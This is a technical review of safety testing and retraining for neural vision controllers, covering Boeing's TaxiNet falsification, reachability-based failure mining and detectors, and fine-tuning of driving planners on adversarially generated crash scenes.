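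The one-point difference in pass rate between the random and Halton versions is 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. But the fall in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is about ten standard errors, so the Halton network was better at staying on the runway.

It is less clear that the Halton sequence caused this. Both networks were trained on images from the same range of conditions, and the paper reports only one network of each kind. The difference could also be due to chance variation in training, which had a large effect on Uesato and colleagues' driving networks.

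After retraining on generic data, the system's performance no longer depended on the time of day or cloud type, even though the training set did not emphasize shadows or dim mornings. The retrained system still had problems at the intersection.

The network trained with more intersection images passed three percentage points more of its runs than the Halton network, a difference of 3.7 standard errors. The difference in runway departures, 0.5% against 0.6%, amounts to about four runs in 4,000 and could be due to chance. Near the intersection, the plane now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway, this network did worse than both networks trained on generic data.

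The overall pass rate could rise despite this because the comparison along the runway uses median robustness. If the median margin on a stretch falls from 1.0 m to 0.7 m, a typical run there performs worse but still passes. A network with smaller margins may also be more vulnerable to conditions the test didn't cover.

The intersection was probably not the main source of the remaining failures either. The Halton network still failed 17% of its runs. If its bad stretch was the same as the original network's, from 1,350 to 1,500 m, it contained only 7.5% of the starting positions. More than half of the failed runs would then have started elsewhere, and fixing the intersection completely would still have left about one run in ten failing.

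### Adding images to the retrained network

The fine-tuning experiments, which Fremont and colleagues report in an appendix, started from the network that had trained on random generic data and met the rule in 82% of runs. The researchers enlarged both its training and validation sets by 20%, and only the source of the extra images differed:

| Extra images | Met the ten-second rule | Change |
|---|---|---|
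| Generic | 85% ± 0.6 | +3 points |
| Learned failure distribution | 82% ± 0.6 | 0 |
| Intersection only, 1,350–1,550 m | 73% ± 0.7 | −9 points |

The generic version did better than both targeted versions. It controls for the effects of extra data and extra training, a control that many retraining studies lack.

The appendix doesn't state the number of runs, so the standard errors again assume 4,000. With that many, the generic version beat the one with the learned failure distribution by 3.6 standard errors. With 1,000 runs, the gap would be 1.8 standard errors, which is much less convincing. In either case, the 12-point gap between the generic and intersection versions would be far too large to explain by chance in the test runs.

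The learned failure distribution came from the cross-entropy sampler. After about 1,200 runs on the 82% network, it placed roughly 79% of its scenarios between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% in the first 200 m. Only about 1% fell in the remaining 70% of the runway. The sampler had correctly found where the network did worst, but its scenarios provided almost no training data for most of the runway.

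Overrepresenting the intersection can't by itself explain the fall to 73%. In the original generic set, 10% of the images came from between 1,350 and 1,550 m. Adding 20% more images, all from that stretch, raised its share to 25% (0.3/1.2). The network trained from scratch with extra emphasis on the intersection had the same share, since half its images came from a 400 m stretch that includes those 200 m, but it met the rule in 86% of runs.

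A shortage of images from the rest of the runway doesn't explain the drop either, because the 73% network still had its whole generic training set. The drop may be due to differences in how the two networks were trained. The 86% network started from scratch and used a generic validation set, while the 73% network continued from earlier weights and used a validation set that also contained extra intersection images. If the researchers used validation error to choose which version of the network to keep, they would have favoured performance at the intersection. The 73% network may also have been an unlucky training run.

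The intersection images may be hard to learn from. If the crossing hides the markings, two nearly identical images can have different correct answers, and the network may start to rely on details that cause errors elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues did not test these explanations.

### Broad coverage before targeted data

The large gain from generic data probably reflects gaps in the original training set. In a follow-up study, *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) take a TaxiNet failure involving shadows as a sign that the network may not have been trained on images from clear afternoons. When whole conditions are missing, a broad sample can fill many gaps at once.

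The failure search contributed little to this gain directly. The researchers generated the generic images with a program they had written before the search, without using TaxiNet's failures to choose them, so a team that had never run a falsifier could have built the same training set. The search did show that the network needed retraining, and the diagnosis showed which problems the generic data had solved and which remained.

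The test also favoured generic data because the test and the generic data came from the same Scenic program. The networks trained on generic data had therefore seen the same mix of conditions that they faced in the test, while the original network had trained on a different selection. The ranking of the networks could change if the test gave more weight to conditions that matter more to an operator.

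The 86% result is weaker evidence for emphasising the intersection than it appears. The 82% network reached 85% with 20% more generic images and some extra training, and the remaining one-point difference is within sampling noise. The network with the intersection emphasis used a smaller training set, which could matter if images are hard to obtain, but a simulator can usually generate more with little effort.

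Targeted data has worked better in other settings. *Scenic* (2020), a longer paper on the scenario language, describes an experiment that began with one image a car detector had misclassified. The researchers varied the scene in many ways to find the cause, then wrote a more general scenario for retraining. The new images improved the detector on its original test set without enlarging the training set. However, that experiment measured detection in single images, while the TaxiNet results depend on how errors build up over 30 seconds of steering.

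Starting with broad coverage therefore looks sensible when engineers don't know what a training set contains. The TaxiNet study doesn't show whether targeted images would help a network that already had good coverage and enough data. It also completed only one full round of search, diagnosis and retraining. The experiment with the learned failure distribution came closest to a second round, since it searched a retrained network, but it did not include a new diagnosis.

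Fremont and colleagues called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", but noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. They planned to repeat the loop, enlarge the training set and try a more complex network.

### Monitors instead of another round of retraining

No second round of VerifAI's search and retraining on TaxiNet seems to have been published. Torfah and colleagues returned to the system in 2021 but left the network unchanged. They used 500 simulations to train a monitor, a small decision tree that predicts when the plane is about to stray and switches to a safer controller. In their simulations, a simple program stood in for a human pilot.

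Their monitor had to give advance warning, so they labelled each moment by what happened after a gap of five time steps, calling the moment safe if the plane met the rule in at least eight of the following ten steps. They also relaxed the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 m and weighted the training so that the monitor would give more false alarms but miss fewer dangerous situations.

A monitor that used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position raised most of its alerts between noon and 6 pm in clear weather. It raised far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, which again suggested that the shadow was the cause. Generic retraining had removed this weakness in 2020, so the 2021 network was evidently not one of the successfully retrained versions. The monitor also has a serious practical drawback, because it takes TaxiNet out of use on many clear afternoons.

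Even with this monitor, the plane often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet from the runway's start, where a long band of black skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks to the monitor's inputs and had it use the last ten time steps. The monitor then handed over control after the plane had been on the marks for a while, and switched back to TaxiNet afterwards. They illustrate the improvement with example runs but do not give a failure rate.

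Fremont and colleagues had included a tyre mark among their search parameters but removed it because it had almost no effect. The two findings are compatible because, as Torfah and colleagues explain, a plane can recover from the brief errors that a small patch causes, while a long band can cause a series of errors that carries it off the runway. A search that varies only the position and appearance of a single mark can easily miss such a failure.

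Skid marks may also explain some of the trouble that Fremont and colleagues found at the start of the runway, since 1,000 feet is about 305 m. If so, taking more images from the first 400 m addressed the problem indirectly. A scenario that varied the length and darkness of the marks would have targeted the cause and might also have helped on other runways.

Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a different safeguard, a run-time check that accepts an image only if it satisfies rules extracted from the network. These rules are meant to identify inputs for which the network's answers are more reliable. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after too many failures in a row it stops or enters a safe mode.

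The check accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 Boeing images. Rejections would probably come in long runs, because dim light or a shadow usually lasts much longer than the gap between two images. In bad conditions, the system might therefore stop far more often than it would if each image had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, in which case three rejections in a row would happen only about 0.6% of the time.

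Torfah and Seshia later applied counterexample-guided refinement to the monitor itself in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*. They tested this on a driving system, again treating the machine-learning components as a black box.

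## TaxiNet: retraining on failures found by reachability analysis

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) also added images of failures to a taxiing network's training data, with better results. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, they found the failures by mapping the whole set of starting states from which the plane leaves the runway, instead of sampling runs. They report that retraining shrank this set by 20%.

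### Backward reachable tubes

The state x consists of the plane's distance p from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. The plane taxis at 5 m/s, and a network and a steering rule guide it using images from X-Plane. At Grant County International Airport, the plane fails if it gets 10 m from the centreline, so its margin is l(x) = 10 − |p|. The value function gives the smallest margin between time t and the end of the run, T:

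V(x, t) = min of l(x(τ)) over all τ from t to T,

where x(τ) is the state at time τ of a plane that is in state x at time t. V(x, 0) is therefore the robustness value for the rule "never get 10 m from the centreline", calculated for every start. The backward reachable tube is the set of starts with V(x, 0) ≤ 0. Chakraborty and colleagues set T to 10 seconds.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the run, where V is simply l. For a short time step δ,

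V(x, t) = min{l(x), V(x′, t + δ)},

where x′ is the state that the controller brings about after δ. Suppose a plane is 6 m to the right of the centreline and points 30° further right, so it drifts sideways at 2.5 m/s. If the network misreads the image and the wheel stays straight, the plane will be 8.5 m out after a second. If the calculation has already found a value of −1 for that next state, the value at 6 m is min{4, −1} = −1. As δ shrinks to zero, the rule becomes a differential equation:

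min{∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, u(x)), l(x) − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here u(x) is the steering command that the network's estimates produce in state x, and f is the resulting rate of change of the state. At each point, either V stays constant along the plane's path or it equals the current margin.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, solved this equation on a grid with 101 points for each of the three state variables, or about a million states. Each additional variable multiplies the size of the grid. To include the time of day and cloud cover, the 2024 study used DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate V. The training loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at sampled states and how far its values at time T are from l. The team trained a separate network for each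 of five runways because training a single network for all five was unstable.

The reachability calculation took about 15 hours, most of which went to rendering roughly a million images and running the taxiing network on them. Training the value network took two of those hours. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that simulating a run from each of a million states, at six seconds per run, would take about 70 days. Each simulated run needs new images all along its path, while the reachability calculation needs only one image per state and reuses the values of later states.

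Most of the saving comes from this reuse rather than from the learned approximation. A grid would have taken about 19 hours, because three times of day and two cloud conditions give only six combinations. The 70 days is also the time for a complete map, which engineers may not need. About 4,000 random runs would take under seven hours and estimate the share of unsafe starts to within about 1.5 percentage points.

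The map labels every state, which helps in building a training set, but the labels are only as accurate as the approximation. The learned tubes showed the same patterns near the runway edges as the earlier grid, although the study gives no error rate for the tubes.

### Markings, edges and darkness

Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation with perfect position estimates and still found unsafe starting states near the runway edges, where the plane has too little room to turn. Retraining the network can't remove these. With the network's actual estimates, many more starting states were unsafe, especially when the plane was near an edge and pointed away from the centreline, because little of the runway was then in the camera's view. More starting states were unsafe on the right half of the runway, where the camera, mounted on the right wing, had a worse view.

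The tube was unusually large for planes that started 110 m along the runway. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the plane off. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the plane taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see. The researchers blended the morning marking into the night image at different strengths, and the network's position error fell as the marking became dimmer. These tests change only the marking, so they are good evidence that it caused the failure.

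Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to find one such failure. At six seconds per run, that is about 15 minutes, so a random search could have found the failure, although someone would still have had to recognise it among the others.

Darkness caused other failures. From some starting positions near the left edge, 190 m along the runway, the network could not detect the centreline at night and the plane left the runway. The same positions were safe in the morning. On some other runways, centreline lights made taxiing at night easier.

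### Why shadows and clouds mattered less

Chakraborty and colleagues found that the plane's evening shadow had no significant effect and that the tubes for clear and overcast mornings were similar. In Fremont and colleagues' study, both shadows and clouds had a large effect. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Fremont and colleagues | Chakraborty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Copy of Boeing's TaxiNet | Network from Stanford research |
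| Failure | Not within 1.5 m of the centreline from ten seconds onwards | Leaving the runway, 10 m from the centreline at Grant County |
| Length of run | 30 s | 10 s |
| Starting positions along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m, including an intersection | 100 to 250 m, on five runways |
| Time of day | Any time from 6 am to 6 pm | Morning, evening and night |
| Weather | Six cloud types, with and without rain | Clear or overcast |

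The specification probably explains part of the difference. Only about a fifth of the failures in the VerifAI study took the plane off the runway. A plane that drifts 3 m off the centreline because of a shadow violates Boeing's rule but isn't in the backward reachable tube.

The times of day may matter too. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), used 9 am, 5 pm and 9 pm. If the later study kept those hours, it missed the early morning and 2 to 3 pm, when Boeing's network did badly.

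The networks also differ. Chakraborty and colleagues refer to *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) for details of theirs. The network in that paper, like the one Julian and colleagues tested, takes small grey images with a fixed average brightness. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the small effect of clouds to a similar averaging step. That explanation is plausible for clouds, which dim the whole image, but less plausible for shadows, which still leave a dark shape after the average brightness is corrected.

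To separate these causes, someone would have to test both networks on the same runway, at the same hours and against both specifications.

### Retraining on the mined images

Chakraborty and colleagues created new training data by rendering images at unsafe states on the Grant County runway, in the morning and at night under clear skies. The simulator supplied the correct position and heading for each image. The researchers oversampled these images, added them to the public data set used to train the original network, and continued training from the old weights with the same settings.

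After retraining, a new map showed 20% less unsafe volume. This is better evidence than a replay of old counterexamples, because the map covers the whole range of starting states and includes any new failures of the retrained network. But it weights all starting states equally, so it doesn't show how often the plane would fail in operation. Fremont and colleagues' pass rates have the same limitation.

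It also isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing failures. When Fremont and colleagues fine-tuned their network, extra generic images helped more than targeted ones. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't train a comparison network on additional ordinary images, and they report only one retrained network. They also don't say which runways and conditions the 20% covers. If it covers mainly Grant County, the test mainly used the runway that supplied the new images.

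The test on a runway at Atlanta is more independent. Over 125 randomly sampled trajectories, the retrained network's prediction error was 10% lower, but this average component error can hide local losses. In part of the Atlanta map, the retrained network failed to keep the plane on the runway from starting positions where the original network had succeeded. The researchers present this as an example of forgetting, but they don't give the size of the region or test the cause. Some of the change could also be chance variation between training runs.

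Other failures remained where another runway merges from the right. The added images showed nothing like this merge, so the network had no examples to learn the correct response from. Boeing's network had similar trouble at an intersection even after Fremont and colleagues added many images of it, so adding images of the merge might not be enough.

Chakraborty and colleagues did one round of retraining and suggest that more rounds could make the controller more robust. The worse region at Atlanta is a reason to map several runways after each round, including some that supplied no training images.

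### A failure detector with a fallback

The same paper also presents a remedy that does not change the taxiing network. A second network, the failure detector, estimates from each camera image the probability that the plane is inside the tube. It was trained on 240,000 images from three runways, labelled automatically using the tubes.

Labels based on the taxiing network's errors would have worked poorly, because some large errors were harmless and some small ones led the plane off the runway. A retraining set chosen by prediction error would have the same problem.

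The team set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed detection rate. For a rate of 99.5%, the detector has to flag any image with an estimated failure probability of at least 1.9%. The guarantee holds only for images like the held-out ones. On evening images from five runways, two of them new to it, the detector caught 99.2% of failures on average and classified 89.8% of images correctly. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, it classified only about 71% correctly, and nearly all the mistakes were false alarms.

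Each time the detector flags an image, the fallback slows the plane by 0.01 m/s. With an earlier detector, Gupta and colleagues had used the same rule:

| Remedy | Unsafe volume before | Unsafe volume after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback with the 2023 detector | 25.75% | 18.24% | 29% |
| Fallback with the 2024 detector | 25.75% | 14.83% | 42% |
| Retraining | Not given | Not given | 20% |

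The 20% reduction from retraining is relative, so the matching figure for the fallback is its 42% relative reduction, not its 10.9-point drop. The two are only roughly comparable, because the fallback result comes from the Grant County runway and the retraining result may cover different conditions.

Both figures also include starts already off the runway, which no remedy could make safe. The 25.75% must refer to a narrower range of starts than the 15 m either side that the 2024 paper gives for Grant County, because a third of that range is off the runway, which already exceeds 25.75%. Gupta and colleagues reported the same 25.75% and used a range of 11 m either side. On that range, starts already off the runway make up 9.1 percentage points of the unsafe volume. The fallback would then have removed about two-thirds of the rest.

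With a retrained network, the plane still taxis at full speed, whereas the fallback delays or stops it. Unsafe volume doesn't measure this difference. With many false alarms, as at San Francisco, the plane might often slow down unnecessarily.

Some of the fallback's gain may also come from only delaying failures. With the detector running, the system processes 25 images per second, so constant alarms would slow the plane by 0.25 m/s every second. After ten seconds it would still be moving at 2.5 m/s, and a plane still on the runway at that point would count as safe even if it left the runway a few seconds later.

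The aircraft model may also favour the fallback. It lets the network command the turning rate directly, so a plane at half speed turns in half the radius. In the model that Katz and colleagues used, and in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the turning rate falls as the plane slows, so slowing down doesn't tighten the turn. Repeating the fallback test with that model would show how much of the 42% depends on the assumption that slowing down tightens the turn.

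Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a fallback that steers by a noisy satellite position whenever the detector raises an alarm. The fallback shrank the tube considerably, though they give no percentage. It keeps the plane moving but needs a second sensor that works when the camera fails.

Engineers could combine retraining with a detector, but the paper doesn't test this. After retraining the network, they would have to recompute the tube and train the detector again, since the detector's training labels are based on the old network's failures.

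### Reachability inside the training loop

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use reachability during training instead of between rounds. They tested the method on simulated aircraft landing and on lane following, not on taxiing. Their loss is

λ₁ · (difference from the original controller) + λ₂ · (growth of the reachable set),

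where the reachable set contains every state the vehicle could get to from a given start, under any view that an image generator can produce. The first term discourages changes to behaviour that already worked, which might have limited the losses at Atlanta. Each training batch mixes random starts with starts from a store of the hardest cases, and the store changes as the controller improves.

They report much stronger safety than existing methods, along with a statistical guarantee. If a verifier proves that a share s of N random starts is safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share is at least

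s − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

For 950 safe starts out of 1,000 and δ = 5%, the bound is 90.7%. It applies only over a fixed number of time steps, and only if the generator can closely reproduce every image the camera might capture. A generator trained without images of merging runways might not meet that condition at Atlanta.

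## Fine-tuning driving planners on crashes generated against them

Adversarial scenario generation can add dangers that are missing from a planner's logs, while resampling recorded scenarios only gives the planner more practice with those already there. It takes an ordinary recorded scene and changes the path of another vehicle, the attacker, until the planner crashes. For these crashes to be useful in training, the attacker has to drive believably and the planner needs some way to learn what it should have done.

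### Picking a plausible attack

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, generated new attacks throughout training, so that the attacks kept up with the planner. They imported 500 Waymo recordings into a lightweight simulator and trained a driving policy there by reinforcement learning. Each scene has one attacker. A motion-prediction network proposes several future paths for it, with a probability Pᵢ for each. CAT compares these with the policy's latest drives through the same scene and picks the path with the highest

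Pᵢ · Σⱼ Qⱼ · Cᵢⱼ,

where Qⱼ is the probability of drive j under the policy. Cᵢⱼ is 0 if the vehicles never touch and αᵏ if they first touch at time step k. The constant α is at most 1, so later collisions, which are harder to predict, can count for less.

Suppose CAT has stored two equally likely drives, and α is 0.99:

| Attacker's path | Probability | Collisions with the stored drives | Score |
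|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.70 | None | 0 |
| Merges gradually | 0.25 | One drive, at step 30 | 0.092 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.05 | Both drives, at step 10 | 0.045 |

CAT picks the gradual merge because drivers rarely cut in sharply, even though a sharp cut-in would cause more crashes. Once the policy has learned to brake for merging cars and its newer drives have replaced the old ones, the merge scores zero and CAT picks the cut-in instead.

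In CAT, the policy has to learn how to avoid a collision by trial and error, using a reward for progress and a penalty for colliding. CAT doesn't supply a correct response.

Zhang and colleagues reported safer driving on held-out scenes in both logged and adversarial traffic. *From Attacks to Curricula* later used CAT as a baseline, with 382 Waymo scenes for training and 98 for testing. A policy trained on unmodified recordings crashed in 18.7% of logged test scenes and 40.3% of adversarial ones. Training with CAT lowered these rates to 16.0% and 35.8%. The improvement on logged traffic is no larger than the standard deviation among the policies trained on recordings, which was 2.7 points.

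### A stand-in for a planner that needs images

SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive are end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car, so they need new images whenever the attacker's path changes. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) report that rendering one 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes 1.4 GPU-hours. They estimate that searching for 50 attacks this way would take about 4,300 GPU-hours. Earlier generators, including LLM-Attacker and Adv-BMT (both 2025), avoid this rendering by working with vehicle positions or laser data, but they don't produce realistic camera images for training.

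Before designing attacks, Seyam and colleagues checked whether the planners crashed because they failed to detect the other vehicle. They used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs real streets and puts the planner's car on a collision course with a vehicle that is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. In about 96% of each planner's collisions, its detector had found the other vehicle at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 m away. They concluded that the planning was at fault. This is reasonable, but a detector can find a car and still get its speed wrong. Rerunning the crashes with perfect perception, as Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet, would be a stronger test.

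If perception mostly works, the search can skip the images. Seyam and colleagues built a stand-in for each planner:

π̂(b) = f(A(b)).

Here b describes the scene using the true positions of vehicles and lanes. The planning head f, the part of the planner that chooses a path, is an exact copy of the original. A is an adapter network that converts b into the features the head normally receives from the image-processing layers. Only the adapter needs training, and it learns to reproduce both the original planner's internal features and its final path on ordinary recordings. The adapter has 0.83 million weights, compared with 86 million in SparseDrive and 92 million in DiffusionDrive.

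The search adjusts the attacker's acceleration and steering at every time step, and simple equations of motion turn these controls into a path that a car could physically drive. The search minimises an objective that falls as the attacker approaches the planner's predicted path and as the two vehicles' arrival times get closer. Other terms penalise leaving the road, hitting other traffic, and harsh steering or braking.

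The stand-in is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in each control would affect the cost, taking the planner's reaction into account. If the planner would swerve left to avoid the attacker, the next adjustment can send the attacker left too. Each attack takes 40 adjustments. The search for 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours, and rendering them took another 70.

The stand-in predicts crashes only roughly. On ordinary recordings, 60% of the collisions it predicted for SparseDrive and 67% of those for DiffusionDrive also occurred with the real planner. It missed 43% of the real SparseDrive's collisions and 46% of the real DiffusionDrive's. In the finished scenes, the original SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 and the original DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. Many of the training scenes were therefore near misses or harmless to the real planner, although they still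 gave it a safer path to learn from.

### Varied attacks and escape labels

Repeated optimisation tends to find the same crash, so Seyam and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm. It sorts possible attacks into a five-by-five grid by approach angle and time gap at contact, and in each cell keeps the attack that gets closest to the car. A sharp cut-in can't replace a head-on attack because they belong in different cells.

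The next step keeps only the closest attack from each recorded scene, which removes much of this variety. The final 50 attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on threats, while those on SparseDrive were more mixed. Seyam and colleagues attribute the difference to the planners' weaknesses. That is plausible because both searches followed the same rule, but the rule may also favour types of attack that naturally end closer to the car.

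Each scene also needs an escape label, a safe path that the planner should learn to produce. The search holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for the path with the most clearance among those that stay on the road, avoid other traffic and keep to the route. A second grid, running from braking to accelerating and from left to right, ensures that the search covers different kinds of response. Scenes are discarded if no path clears the attacker by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay, which removed 15% of the attacks.

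Seyam and colleagues then fine-tuned only the planning head on a mixture of ordinary driving and the 50 rendered attack scenes. They repeated each attack scene eight times, so the attacks made up about 13.6% of the training samples.

### Results and the transfer test

Three other kinds of data served as baselines, each with 50 scenes from the same renderer. Recovery scenes moved the planner's own car off course and demonstrated the return. Scripted scenes placed stationary or oncoming vehicles in its way. Near-miss scenes followed Challenger, a generator whose attackers pass close to the recorded car without hitting it. Their label was the recorded path. In a transfer test, each planner also trained on the attacks designed for the other.

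The table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three fine-tuning runs, with standard deviations where the paper reports them:

| Data added | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery | 23.8% ± 2.5 | 34.7% ± 3.7 |
| Scripted | 17.9% ± 1.0 | 34.3% ± 1.5 |
| Near misses | 19.1% ± 0.9 | 38.8% ± 4.5 |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
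| Attacks on this planner | 12.2% ± 0.8 | 19.2% ± 4.6 |

Fine-tuning each planner on attacks designed for it roughly halved its collision rate. Most of SparseDrive's gain didn't depend on the target, since attacks designed for DiffusionDrive accounted for 12.3 of the 15.8 points. DiffusionDrive got only 6.7 of its 18.3 points from attacks designed for SparseDrive.

On both planners, all three runs fine-tuned on the planner's own attacks scored better than all three fine-tuned on the other planner's attacks. If the source of the attacks made no difference, this would happen on a given planner one time in 20. Each planner did better with its own attacks, so neither set of scenes was simply better overall. However, each planner had only one set of attacks, so repeating the training doesn't show how much the result would vary with a new search for attacks.

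The labels mattered too. The scripted scenes had labels from a different path generator. When Seyam and colleagues replaced them with their own escape labels, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Attacks optimised against SparseDrive gave the same rate, so for DiffusionDrive they were no better than a simple script with good labels.

The improvement was also uneven across types of collision. On NeuroNCAP's scale, where 5 is the maximum, SparseDrive's score rose from 3.40 to 4.91 for vehicles approaching from the side but only from 3.69 to 4.01 for oncoming ones. Fine-tuning on scripted scenes or near misses gave higher scores for oncoming vehicles, at 4.13 and 4.28 respectively.

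Seyam and colleagues tested the fine-tuned planners on recordings of ordinary driving. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 0.094% to 0.088% after fine-tuning, but its average distance from the recorded path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 m. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 0.079% to 0.071%, and its distance from the recorded path was almost unchanged. This was an open-loop test, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned planners brake too often over a whole drive. The study also didn't include a planner fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary driving alone.

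### Why SparseDrive starts at 28% in one study and 53% in another

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) also tested SparseDrive on NeuroNCAP, but the original planner crashed in 52.7% of their runs. Fine-tuning lowered this to 28.2%, almost exactly the other study's rate before fine-tuning. The crash rate of UniAD, an older planner, fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. That drop is about one standard error even if all 2,000 runs per planner are treated as independent, which they aren't, because they are 100 variations on each of 20 set-ups.

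Theocharous and colleagues aim their attacks at the recorded car's path, independently of the planner. They make an editable 3D reconstruction of a recorded street, pick a point that the car will reach 5 to 15 seconds later, and search for a drivable path that brings another vehicle there at the same time. The escape label is a swerve that rejoins the route or, where stopping is enough, a braked version of the recorded drive. The generator found feasible attacks in 979 of 1,060 attempts. The researchers selected 259 of these for rendering, accepted 188 after quality checks and trained on 100.

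Neither paper explains why the starting rates differ, but their results suggest that most of the gap comes from collisions with stationary vehicles. In *CriticalScenes*, the original SparseDrive hit stationary vehicles in 56.3% of runs. Seyam and colleagues don't report its collision rate for this category, but they give it a score of 4.94 out of 5. DiffusionDrive scored lower, at 4.81, and collided in only 6.8% of runs. If SparseDrive's rate was no higher than 6.8%, stationary vehicles account for at least two-thirds of the gap, because the overall rate is the average of the rates for the three categories.

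Such a large difference in one category suggests that the set-ups differed. Seyam and colleagues used the released planner with its processing steps unchanged. The other team may have used a different version, converted the planner's output into motion differently, or configured the stationary scenes differently. The two papers don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

The final rates of 12.2% and 28.2% therefore don't show that the model-aware attacks are more than twice as good. Half of the improvement in *CriticalScenes* also came from stationary vehicles, which the same planner already avoided almost every time in the other study.

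Theocharous and colleagues also changed SparseDrive, which chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths. They added nine paths, based on their escape labels, to the original 18. Adding the paths without fine-tuning raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement required training. But without a fine-tuned 18-path planner for comparison, it is unclear how much the new paths contributed.

### Unavoidable crashes and learned stopping

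Training on attacks that no driver could escape can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a policy earns 50 points for completing a route and 25 for getting halfway, and loses 100 for a crash. If 20% of scenes end in an unavoidable crash halfway, driving earns an average of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 75 = 25 points. If 60% do, the average is −25, so a policy that never sets off does better because it earns 0.

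Each study defines an avoidable scene differently:

| Study | Condition for keeping a scene or treating it as avoidable |
|---|---|
| Seyam and colleagues | Some path clears the attacker by 4 m after a one-second delay |
| *CriticalScenes* | A path search finds a swerve, or braking leaves a safety margin |
| *From Attacks to Curricula* | A rule-based driver that knows every vehicle's future path avoids a crash and completes 85% of the route |
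| *ScenePilot* | Immediate braking or swerving at the car's physical limits could prevent a crash |

The last two conditions may allow scenes that are unavoidable in practice, because no real driver knows the future or reacts instantly.

*From Attacks to Curricula* used its rule-based driver to retrain the attack generator. For each recorded scene, it paired an attack that the driver survived with one that it didn't, and trained the generator to favour the first. The share of unsolvable attacks fell from 4.0% to 0.1%, while the typical time to collision hardly changed. Policies trained on the new attacks crashed in 14.8% of logged scenes, compared with 16.0% for CAT, and completed 77.8% of the route instead of 75.7%. These results fit the idea that unsolvable scenes make policies drive too cautiously, but the differences are similar in size to the variation between training runs. There was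 also little to gain from removing unsolvable attacks, since they made up only 4% of the original set.

Choosing scenes to match the policy's current ability had a larger effect on logged traffic. The paper combines this sampling with its solvable attacks and calls the method learnability-guided training. A predictor estimates the probability p that the current policy will succeed in a scene, and training draws scenes in proportion to 1 − p. To keep the predictor accurate as the policy changes, the method also gives it the policy's current actions in 149 fixed situations. Of the 10% of cases with the highest predicted probability of failure, 88.5% ended in failure. The crash rate fell to 11.8% in logged traffic and 31.4% in adversarial traffic. This sampling rule would work badly without the solvability step, because a scene that no policy can survive would always get the highest weight.

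A policy can also learn to stop even when a crash is avoidable, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (*ScenePilot*, 2026) warn that fine-tuning for too long can produce this behaviour. They use reinforcement learning to train the attacker to maximise the risk to the car. When a crash comes too close to being physically unavoidable, the training signal switches from raising the risk to restoring a way out.

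Fine-tuning on scenes generated by ScenePilot cut a controller's average collision rate from 85.4% to 7.2% on held-out routes. Fine-tuning on scenes from ChatScene (2024), an earlier generator, cut it to 13.4%. ScenePilot's advantage came mainly from lane changes and unprotected left turns. ChatScene did better on both kinds of obstacle scene, with collision rates of 5.0% and 2.5%, compared with 20.0% and 17.5% for ScenePilot.

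To avoid choosing a controller that had learned to stop, Ruan and colleagues followed ChatScene's procedure. They tested saved versions of the network at intervals and chose the one with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They chose 30% because attacks typically begin after that point. A controller that stopped soon after 30% would still qualify, but the chosen controllers probably drove farther, because their overall score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.53 to 0.90.

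The 7.2% is still better than a single controller could achieve, because Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each of eight traffic situations and tested it only on that situation. The controller also receives only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its turning rate and whether a vehicle is in front. It has no direct information about a car approaching from the side, so slowing down may be the best it can learn.

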